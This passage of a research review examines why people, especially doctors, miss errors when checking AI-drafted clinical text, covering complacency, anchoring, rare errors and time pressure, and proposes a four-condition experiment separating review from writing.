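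At the uninterrupted rate, the missing 33 words would take about 75 seconds to write. If each essay had three or four interruptions, that is roughly 20 to 25 seconds per interruption, around a hundred times the 200 milliseconds in Borst and colleagues' model. The two figures are compatible because the model's figure is the time needed to restore one item, such as a position in a word, while a student returning to an essay may have to reread a paragraph and work out what she meant to say next.

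A doctor who stops in the middle of her reply to check part of an AI draft also interrupts herself, though she can choose when. The draft is about the same patient, so it might help her resume her train of thought, or it might replace what she had meant to write. Foroughi and colleagues measured the essays but not the puzzles, so their experiment is evidence that switching harms writing, but it doesn't show whether people also check less accurately just after they stop writing. Interruptions generally do less harm at a natural break in the work, such as the end of a sentence, which is where Leijten's students usually chose to make their corrections.

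## How well people check AI drafts while producing the final text

In a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors each edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

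PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors in the drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Even so, 95% of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% agreed that they reduced cognitive workload, and 75% considered them safe to use.

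Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine per draft) sent the erroneous drafts unchanged. They made up roughly half to two-thirds of those who missed the error. Because they added no text, writing is very unlikely to have distracted them, unless they were still thinking about an earlier message or typed something and deleted it. Another four to eight doctors per draft changed something else but left the error in. Multiple resource theory could explain the misses by doctors who made edits, but it explains little about the misses by those who changed nothing.

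Five to seven doctors corrected each error, and they had to edit the draft to do so. Their edits therefore don't show that editing helps people notice errors.

The missed typo doesn't fit well with an explanation based on working memory. In Larigauderie and colleagues' 1998 experiment, a second task hardly affected the detection of typing errors within a single word, yet at least 13 doctors missed the misspelt medicine, about as many as missed the signs of a blood clot. One typo isn't enough to rule out the working memory explanation, and readers may not know how to spell unusual drug names. But the doctors may not have read the drafts closely.

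The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study always checked the drafts while also preparing the reply, so the study measures how many errors they missed but can't show that writing caused any of the misses. Biro and colleagues suggest automation complacency as one cause, since most of the drafts were sound. Without a count of false alarms, it is also unclear whether the doctors had low sensitivity to errors or a high criterion for flagging them.

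### Editing compared with writing from scratch

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's drafts before and after doctors edited them. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they returned to the same cases and edited the model's drafts. Three other doctors then rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced.

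| | Written without AI | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Median time per note | 69.5 seconds | none | 32.0 seconds |

The edited notes were better than the ones the doctors wrote themselves and took less than half the time. They were rated slightly less complete and less correct than the unedited drafts, but the differences may not be real, because the raters saw each unedited draft six times. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the differences were no longer significant. Doctors may also leave out details on purpose when they shorten a wordy draft, so a less complete note isn't necessarily a sign of distraction.

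One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. This is far better than the result in Biro's simulation, but it concerns a single error, and the doctors had already written their own notes on the same patient. Writing those notes would have made the invented splint easier to spot and the editing faster, so the 32 seconds may be too low for a doctor new to the case.

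Song and colleagues can therefore compare editing with writing. They had no condition in which doctors only looked for errors, so they can't tell whether editing made doctors worse at finding them.

### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note from the recording. The doctor was present, so she can in principle check the draft against her memory of the consultation.

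*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences had content omitted from the notes. About 44% of the invented sentences and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Estimates of how many notes contain errors vary much more. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, found at least one confirmed failure in 28% to 97% of notes, depending on the standard the auditors applied. A reviewer's miss rate must also depend on that standard, because the same doctor will appear to miss far more errors if the auditors count every lost detail as one.

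Some failures should be easy to see. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mentions that two of the three scribes in that audit recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

O'Kane and colleagues say that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated using this older technology. At first, 63.6% of the notes contained at least one clinically significant error. That share fell to 14.7% after professional transcriptionists edited the notes, and to 7.8% after the doctors reviewed and signed them.

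The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41, and the doctors then cut it by about half, to 21. The doctors' lower percentage doesn't show that having other work to do made them check less well, because they received only the errors that the transcriptionists had left, which were probably the hardest to find. Many of the original errors were misheard words, such as "cereal" for "serial", which stand out more than a fluent sentence about something that never happened.

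### Noticing what a draft leaves out

O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A doctor can see a wrong dose on the page and question it. But if the draft leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, she has to remember the allergy while she reads and realise that the draft doesn't mention it. On the working-memory account, omissions should be the errors she misses most often when she writes while reviewing.

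AI systems are worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered content. Fox and colleagues had language models score pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where 50% is chance.

People may not share the weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although four errors are too few to show a modest difference. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewing AI summaries of medical texts found 50.4% of the omissions without help. When software highlighted important source sentences that the summary seemed to omit, they found 60.3% themselves, and 79.0% came to light during the reviews. The assisted reviews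 took no longer. This preliminary study of 75 reviews fits the idea that omissions are easier to catch when the reviewer has something to look at, but it doesn't show whether writing makes them harder to catch.

Doctors also leave things out deliberately. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their AI drafts, then checked the notes the six doctors had written for the same cases without AI. In 21 of those 36 notes, the doctor had left out the same item as the AI draft. A doctor who doesn't add the missing item to a draft may have noticed the omission and decided it didn't matter.

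### What clinicians change in their notes

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medicines. Some passages fell into more than one category. Changes to terminology and style were much less common. One draft listed an epilepsy medicine as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician corrected this to 500 mg.

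If most edits are as light as this one, multiple resource theory predicts little conflict between checking and writing. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their study doesn't show what clinicians overlook.

According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes required more complex reasoning, and drew more scrutiny from insurers and lawyers, reported more effort correcting errors, restoring lost details and rewriting passages. Some used the AI only for the sections they considered reliable. Writing would be most likely to interfere with checking in this group because they write much more.

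Few studies measure how long editing takes. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, about eight times as long as the Seoul doctors spent on a discharge note. The notes were different kinds, but a clinician who edits for several minutes has much more opportunity to lose track of what she has checked.

### Time and effort in live use

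In a real clinic, doctors can ignore AI drafts. Hu and colleagues describe a trial in which physicians used 17.5% of AI-drafted replies and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both percentages refer to all the drafts, the physicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used nearly unchanged. In Biro's simulation, more than a third of the doctors sent the erroneous drafts unchanged. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how passively doctors accept drafts, partly because its participants had to deal with every one. Still, a doctor who ignores a draft may just prefer to write her own reply, and hasn't necessarily checked the draft and found it wrong.

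The evidence that drafts save time is mixed. In a trial covering 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer replies. Another trial, with 162 clinicians, found no change in reading or writing time, although the clinicians reported less task load and exhaustion. A New York University study found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The researchers warned that reviewing and editing might offset the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, along with a near-universal need for edits. Among studies of AI scribes, O'Kane and colleagues found that those with declared financial ties to the product reported savings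 more consistently than those without.

The extra reading time could mean that doctors check the drafts, since they now have two texts to read, but it doesn't measure how well they check. The lower task load could mean that replying from a draft leaves doctors with capacity to spare, in which case multiple resource theory predicts little interference. But the work would also feel easier if they had stopped checking carefully.

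How much a clinician still has to write after receiving a draft depends partly on the clinician. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that the best models they tested would reduce a primary care clinician's edits by 25% to 26%. When they used one clinician's reply as another's draft, the reduction was 24%. Much of the editing therefore seems to reflect personal preference, so heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean the draft was wrong. These estimates come from comparing texts, and nobody used the drafts to answer patients.

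Seegmiller and colleagues also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas 2% of drafts from models with minimal guidance included such questions. A doctor who would have asked whether the pain is getting worse must notice that the question is missing from the draft and write it herself. Checking and writing are both hardest in this case, because she is looking for something absent and has no wording to start from.

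Better AI drafts can reduce how much people have to write without making errors much less common. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients and thought that drafts from two models run by the hospital would take less editing than drafts from Epic, a widely used health-record system. The hospital's drafts were clearly more complete and empathetic, but the difference in correctness was smaller. If writing interferes with review, doctors should catch more errors in such drafts because they have less to write, though they may catch fewer if they relax when a draft looks good.

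### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend checking AI output. She divides this burden into three parts in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article on the Kansas Press Association's website.

Checking a draft is mentally demanding because it's hard to know when to stop. A doctor writing a reply can tell when she has answered the patient's question, but when she checks a draft, she doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Each error she finds also adds time, because she has to correct it and then check the correction. Checking is also less motivating than writing, because she may spend an hour on it without finding an error or making visible progress.

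Only the time part of Feigh's account involves writing. The other two parts would also burden a reviewer who only read, so the account gives reasons to expect missed errors even without resource conflict.

A reviewer can also leave the checking to someone else. *AI Debt* argues that the person who saves time with AI is often not the one who has to check its output. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note after a glance saves a few minutes, but the next clinician has to work out whether the examination in the note took place. Measuring only the first doctor's time would show the minutes saved but not the next clinician's extra work.

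### Suggestions that appear during typing

A doctor with a finished AI draft can write her own sentence before checking the draft. She has less control over when she checks a suggestion that appears at the cursor, because it arrives while she is deciding what to write next. Of the everyday AI tools, these inline suggestions probably come closest to making people review and compose at the same time.

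Bhat and colleagues interviewed writers who used a tool that suggests text as they type, but didn't measure how many false statements the writers accepted. The rate at which people reject suggestions is a poor measure of how well they check them. Suppose a doctor types "You can start swimming again after" and the tool offers "one week". She may reject it because she knows the answer is two weeks, because she wants to mention eye drops first, or because she was already typing and never read it. Only the first is a successful check. Acceptance is just as hard to interpret, since she may take the suggestion to save typing and then change "one" to "two". To measure what writers overlook, a researcher would have to plant false suggestions, count how many remain in the finished text, and compare that with how many people miss when they review text without also writing.

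### Flagging an error and supplying the correction

None of these studies compared review alone with review plus writing, and the closest comparison among them used numbers instead of text. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone judged whether each figure was correct. Half, chosen at random, also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong.

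In a study by Beck and colleagues, people who had to correct the figures they flagged as wrong flagged fewer of them than people who only had to flag errors. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitude to AI.

Participants seem to have set a higher criterion for objecting, presumably because objecting now meant more work, and there is no sign that their sensitivity to errors fell. Resource conflict is an unlikely explanation, because they entered the value only after deciding that the AI's figure was wrong. A doctor who would have to look up the current vaccination schedule and rewrite a paragraph has a much stronger reason than they did to let a doubtful sentence stand.

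The kind of error affected accuracy far more than the extra typing did. Participants corrected 82% of figures with mistaken digits, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. This suggests many people lacked the knowledge to catch the harder errors, however hard they tried.

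Entering a number is much easier than composing a reply, so the experiment doesn't establish whether real writing would also reduce sensitivity. But it does show that a study of writers could mislead if it counted only missed errors. By that measure, Beck and colleagues would have found that people review less accurately when they also have to produce the correct text, and they could easily have blamed interference between the two tasks.

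## Why reviewers miss AI errors, with and without extra load

In experiments where people only had to make a judgment or answer a question, they still missed many errors in AI text. This suggests that writing at the same time isn't the main reason reviewers miss them.

### Errors missed when reviewing is the only task

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Sampura Research led the team, which included one author each from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. Many of the questions resembled AI oversight tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot was lying or a robot's plan was safe.

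One group answered without help. A second saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason. A third worked through the question in smaller steps, most of which Google's Gemini had already filled in. Each group's answer was the most common one among three people.

| Help | Questions | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|
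| Sonnet's suggested answers | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's filled-in steps | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |
| | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall scores barely changed because a large loss and a large gain nearly cancelled out. Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong when it answered alone. Groups of three people answered about 500 of those correctly without help, but only about 280 with Sonnet's suggestions. With the suggestions, they correctly answered about 190 more of the questions Sonnet got right.

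The 36.7% measures how often people without help knew or could work out the answer to questions Sonnet got wrong. It is not quite an error-detection rate, because these people never saw an AI answer to accept or reject. Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning people to the three groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used random assignment. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. (In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5.) Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting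 wrong answer to others.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77% against 65%).

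AI help doesn't always make people worse on the questions the AI gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct. Where the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Because their accuracy without help was so low, these participants had less room to get worse than Shi's did.

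### Complacency and rare errors

A doctor who has approved forty sound AI-written drafts in a row has some reason to skim the next one. Skimming for that reason is called automation complacency, and it can occur even if she has nothing else to do.

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026) is a small study in which 18 people wearing an augmented-reality display followed a language model's instructions, some of which were wrong. Participants who trusted the model more over-relied on it more often, and eye tracking showed that they checked less. Trust may have reduced their checking, or checking less may have preserved their trust because they noticed fewer errors.

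Even a reviewer who reads every word will miss more errors when errors are rare, because she needs stronger evidence to conclude that a given claim is wrong. Signal detection theory shows by how much. If a proportion p of the claims are wrong, and missing an error is as costly as flagging a correct claim, the criterion that minimises her mistakes is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

The reviewer in the earlier invented example had a sensitivity of 1.81 when working alone. If 20% of claims are wrong, her best criterion is 0.77, and she catches about 56% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, her best criterion rises to 2.15, and she catches about 11%, even though she is just as good at telling wrong claims from right ones. In medicine, a missed error usually does more harm than a needless check, so her criterion should be lower than these values, but it should still rise as errors become rarer.

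People behave roughly like this when they search images. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Later experiments indicated that the extra misses came mainly from a higher criterion.

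Past reliability can also make people slow to notice when a system gets worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total. In one study, the quality of AI chess advice dropped partway through. Participants' performance fell sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time, so neither rare errors nor a long run of good answers can explain their results. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the advice was usually wrong, yet people with access to it almost stopped answering "I don't know". They may have trusted it because they had used better AI systems elsewhere. They may also have had no way to tell that the advice was bad.

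### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Once the doctor has read "one week" in a draft, she may settle on ten days when she would otherwise have said two weeks. This pull towards a number or answer that a person has already seen is called anchoring. Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. The doctor's initial estimate is 14 days, the AI's is 7 and her final answer is 10, so the weight is (10 − 14) / (7 − 14), or about 0.57. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

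In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI's figure influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier figure did. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been correct.

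Moving halfway towards a good adviser's estimate is sensible, and the experts' estimates improved overall with the AI. A weight of 0.5 is therefore not by itself a sign of carelessness, but moving that far does harm when the advice is wrong and the expert can't tell.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its answer, as we would expect if they went wrong mainly because they saw the answer too early. Withholding the answer altogether may work better. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict.

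Checking a claim after reading it can strengthen its anchoring effect. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias* (2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online. A doctor who searches for "swimming one week after cataract surgery" may find a page that agrees with the draft and stop searching.

### Fluent explanations and missing knowledge

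Language models explain wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions using an AI's prediction, shown either by itself or with an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't change. People spent the most time on the most persuasive explanations, but the extra time didn't make them more accurate. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

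Shi and colleagues found something similar when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. Among people who chose one of the suggestions, only 11% chose the right one on questions about lying chatbots, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred, both lower than if they had picked at random. The order of the suggestions can't explain this, because it was random, and people couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. Perhaps the reasons given for the wrong answer were more convincing. People may also have found the same wrong answer plausible on their own, since their errors overlapped with Sonnet's even when they worked without it.

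Often the reviewer simply doesn't know the right answer. Liu separates this from being misled by comparing people's accuracy before and after they see wrong advice:

change = accuracy after wrong advice − accuracy before it

Liu found that misleading AI advice reduced accuracy in both a study of art and a study of dermatology. However, people would have made some of the same errors without the advice. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases on which the AI is wrong, and she is right on 60 before seeing its advice and 45 afterwards. She gets 55 cases wrong with the advice, but she would have got 40 wrong without it, so the advice lowered her accuracy by 15 percentage points.

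The same comparison helps interpret Shi's main result. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were wrong 63.3% of the time without help and 79.4% of the time with its suggestions. The difficulty of the questions could therefore account for about four-fifths of the errors people made with suggestions, and the suggestions for only about one-fifth. Measuring only the people who saw suggestions would greatly overstate how many errors the AI caused.

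Knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will correct an error, though. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work to review with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part. They were less likely to correct a mark that was too harsh if they thought an AI had given it. PsyPost reports that the remaining unfairness in the marks was 22% larger when the harsh mark was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's, and that the label made no significant difference when the mark was too generous.

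The work and the mark were identical under both labels, so the teachers had the same knowledge and the same amount to do. A lack of knowledge or mental resources therefore can't explain why they corrected the mark less when it was labelled "AI". They seem to have wanted more evidence before overruling the AI, but only when its marking was strict.

### Complacency when people have several tasks

The idea that complacency depends on other work comes from flight-simulator research. In a study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught far fewer when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the faults very efficiently, and the automation's reliability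 made no difference.

All three tasks needed the eyes, so multiple resource theory predicts that they would conflict. But the conflict was the same for people with constant and variable automation, and the two groups still differed greatly in how many faults they noticed. Their allocation policy is a better explanation. People with constant automation apparently learned that they could leave it alone and gave their attention to the tracking and the fuel, while people with variable automation had a reason to keep checking it.

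In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey similarly argued that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. In one follow-up to the 1993 study, researchers put the automated display in the centre of the screen, on top of the tracking task. People still missed faults, so having to look away from the tracking task can't have been the only cause.

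Later work supports only part of the claim. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996) compared people doing all three simulator tasks, people who only monitored the engines, and people doing a simple watching task. The automation failed once in the session. Both the people doing all three tasks and those doing the simple watching task were more likely to catch the failure if it came early in the session than if it came late. Long, dull monitoring can therefore reduce detection even when a person has nothing else to do.

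Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have mostly linked automation bias to multitasking but have also found it in single-task studies, perhaps because some output is hard to verify. That difficulty probably explains why the simulator results don't carry over fully to AI text. People who only monitor engine gauges can do nearly perfectly by paying attention, because a reading outside the normal range is visibly wrong. A false recovery time in an AI draft looks like a true one, so a reviewer with no other task may pay full attention and still miss it.

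Other tasks could therefore make complacency worse without causing it. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, the doctors who sent faulty AI drafts unchanged had a series of messages to get through. A doctor with several patients waiting may skim a usually reliable draft because another task seems more urgent. On this account, she should skim just as much whether that task is writing or arranging furniture.

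### Time limits

Two 2026 experiments put people under time pressure while they used AI, with different results. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people solved puzzles with and without the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it.

People were less accurate under the time limit, but it hardly changed how often they followed bad advice. Among those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, 74.6% followed it without a limit and 72.3% with one.

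The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI's figure when they had to hurry. Wrong advice didn't overturn their correct estimates more often under time pressure, but the estimates it led to were further from the truth.

The difference may come from how people got the advice. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate beside the image, so using it saved time. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat and ask, which took some of their 30 seconds. Earlier results also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it decreased reliance.

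A time limit is also a poor substitute for a second task, because having less time to read causes errors by itself. So neither experiment can show what would happen if people had enough time but also had to write.

### Whether pressure lowers sensitivity or raises acceptance

Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough calculation of sensitivity and criterion if rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm. Their third experiment, with 450 people, allows the same calculation for incentives. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance at $20 for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

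| Condition | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| No bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

Under the time limit, sensitivity fell to about zero, so people rejected correct advice at least as often as wrong advice. Their criterion also fell, meaning they rejected advice more readily overall. It should have risen if pressure simply makes people accept more.

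The evidence is weak, however. Shaw and Nave found no statistically reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed advice (p = 0.10). Some people may have asked the chatbot and then run out of time, which would look like a rejection. The rates also cover only puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and combine people who may have behaved very differently.

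The bonus and feedback had a much clearer effect. People rejected twice as much of the wrong advice and slightly less of the correct advice, so they had become better at telling them apart. Much of the failure without incentives must therefore have come from people not using abilities they had, since a 20-cent bonus would not remove a permanent shortage of mental resources.

Feedback may have mattered more than money. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, small payments did not significantly change the effect of AI access on how often people said they didn't know. Beck and colleagues' bonus for checking company figures made no meaningful difference either. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Feedback also shows people that the chatbot is often wrong, whereas a doctor rarely finds out so quickly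 that a draft she has sent was wrong.

Other results look more like a change of criterion. With AI help, Shi's participants recognised fewer of the unsafe robot plans (81% or 85%, depending on the help, compared with 90% without it) but more of the safe ones. They had become more willing to call a plan safe. In the art study that Liu reanalysed, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Some of them may have been more suspicious of all advice without being better at recognising bad advice.

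### Experiments with a second task

Experiments that vary people's mental load while they use AI are only beginning to appear, and some won't answer the question about writing. Cao (2026) has registered a trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, with about 600 people in China and the United States, but has not reported results. Participants will solve easy and difficult problems with correct or incorrect AI recommendations. The trial will test whether people follow bad advice more when the problem is harder. It won't test the effect of a second task, because participants will work on one problem at a time.

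*Unveiling users' algorithm trust* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) both examine how load affects trust. Trust may influence how carefully people check, but people can say they distrust an AI and still miss its errors. In Rejc's first study, with 36 people, those who felt more mentally loaded trusted the AI less, so we can't assume that busy people become more trusting.

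*Too Distracted to Think Straight?* (Glinkowski, 2026) came closest to testing the review of AI text under load, but its participants were language models instructed to answer as young adults. Each judged whether AI-written statements were true after doing no other task, one simple task or several. Accuracy fell under the heaviest load but not significantly under the lighter one. Glinkowski warns against treating the results as evidence about real people, and a language model has no human working memory for the extra tasks to occupy.

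None of these experiments compares a verbal load with an equally hard spatial one. The time limits were neither verbal nor spatial. The flight-simulator tasks were mostly visual and spatial, and no study replaced the tracking with a verbal task. Glinkowski's extra tasks included removing tags from a sentence and writing it in reverse word order, but there was no equally hard spatial task.

The results therefore support the general idea that people have limited attention and don't always use it for checking. Kahneman's theory of a single supply of effort can explain them as well as Wickens's theory of separate resources can.

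## An experiment to separate the explanations, and what they advise for review work

Comparing review alone with review plus writing would show whether writing makes people miss errors in AI text. To find out why, an experimenter also needs a condition where people alternate between reviewing and writing, and one where the second task is as hard as writing but uses no words.

### The four conditions

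Participants check 50 claims from AI-written advice to patients and press a key whenever they think a claim is wrong. The experimenter has made 10 of the claims false. Participants first study a one-page fact sheet until they can answer questions about it, so that they don't miss errors simply because they don't know the facts. Some errors contradict the fact sheet and others contradict an earlier claim. Typing errors would be a poor choice because people can find most of them with little working memory.

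The experimenter assigns each participant at random to one of four groups:

- One group only reviews.
- One group reviews while composing sentences in a window beside the AI text.
- One group reviews while solving a puzzle in that window, placing identical counters on a grid so that no two share a row, column or diagonal.
- One group alternates between two minutes of review and two minutes of composing, and sees only one window at a time.

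Identical counters are better than furniture on a floor plan because people might silently name the furniture. A few stray words probably wouldn't matter, though. In *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?*, words in a second task disturbed people's memory for other words when people had to judge the meaning of the words in the second task, but not when they only had to judge location. Participants should compose sentences about something unrelated to the AI text, such as train travel, so that they are unlikely to mix up the two.

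Some errors are much easier to find than others. In Leijten and colleagues' sentence-completion experiment, differences between sentences accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy that the model attributed to people or sentences. Each claim therefore needs a true and a false version. Each group should see both versions equally often, but no person should see both versions of the same claim. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) uses a similar precaution. Its participants judge voices with and without a second task, and never hear both the real and fake recordings of the same words within one task.

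Each claim stays on the screen for 12 seconds in every condition, so all four groups have ten minutes with the AI text. The alternating group needs another ten minutes for its writing. Participants who compose or solve puzzles during the review will still look away from the claims, so the software could use an eye tracker to count down the 12 seconds only while a person is looking at the claim. If the loss of accuracy then disappeared, the likely cause would be too little reading time.

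### Matching difficulty and scoring both tasks

Composing has no right answer, which makes it hard to match with a puzzle. The experimenter could give participants a few words and 30 seconds to use them all in a grammatical sentence, then count successes as with the puzzle. Writing such a sentence takes less planning than writing a real reply to a patient, however.

*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a way to set the difficulty. Researchers found the hardest level at which each participant was right on 80% of trials, separately for remembering digits and for a spatial task. Participants recalled the digits equally well when the researchers varied the spatial task from below that level to above it. The same method could set the number of words in each sentence and the size of each puzzle.

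Two tasks with the same success rate may still take up different amounts of attention. The experimenter can check this by having people respond to occasional beeps while they compose or solve puzzles, with nothing to review. If both tasks slow these responses equally, but composing reduces review accuracy more than puzzles do, the difference is more likely to come from composing's use of words than from its general difficulty.

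The experiment should also test at least two levels of difficulty, because tasks that are too easy may show no interference, and tasks that are too hard may hide the difference between composing and the puzzle. According to *Resource-sharing in multiple-component working memory*, even a theory with separate resources predicts a general loss once any resource reaches its limit.

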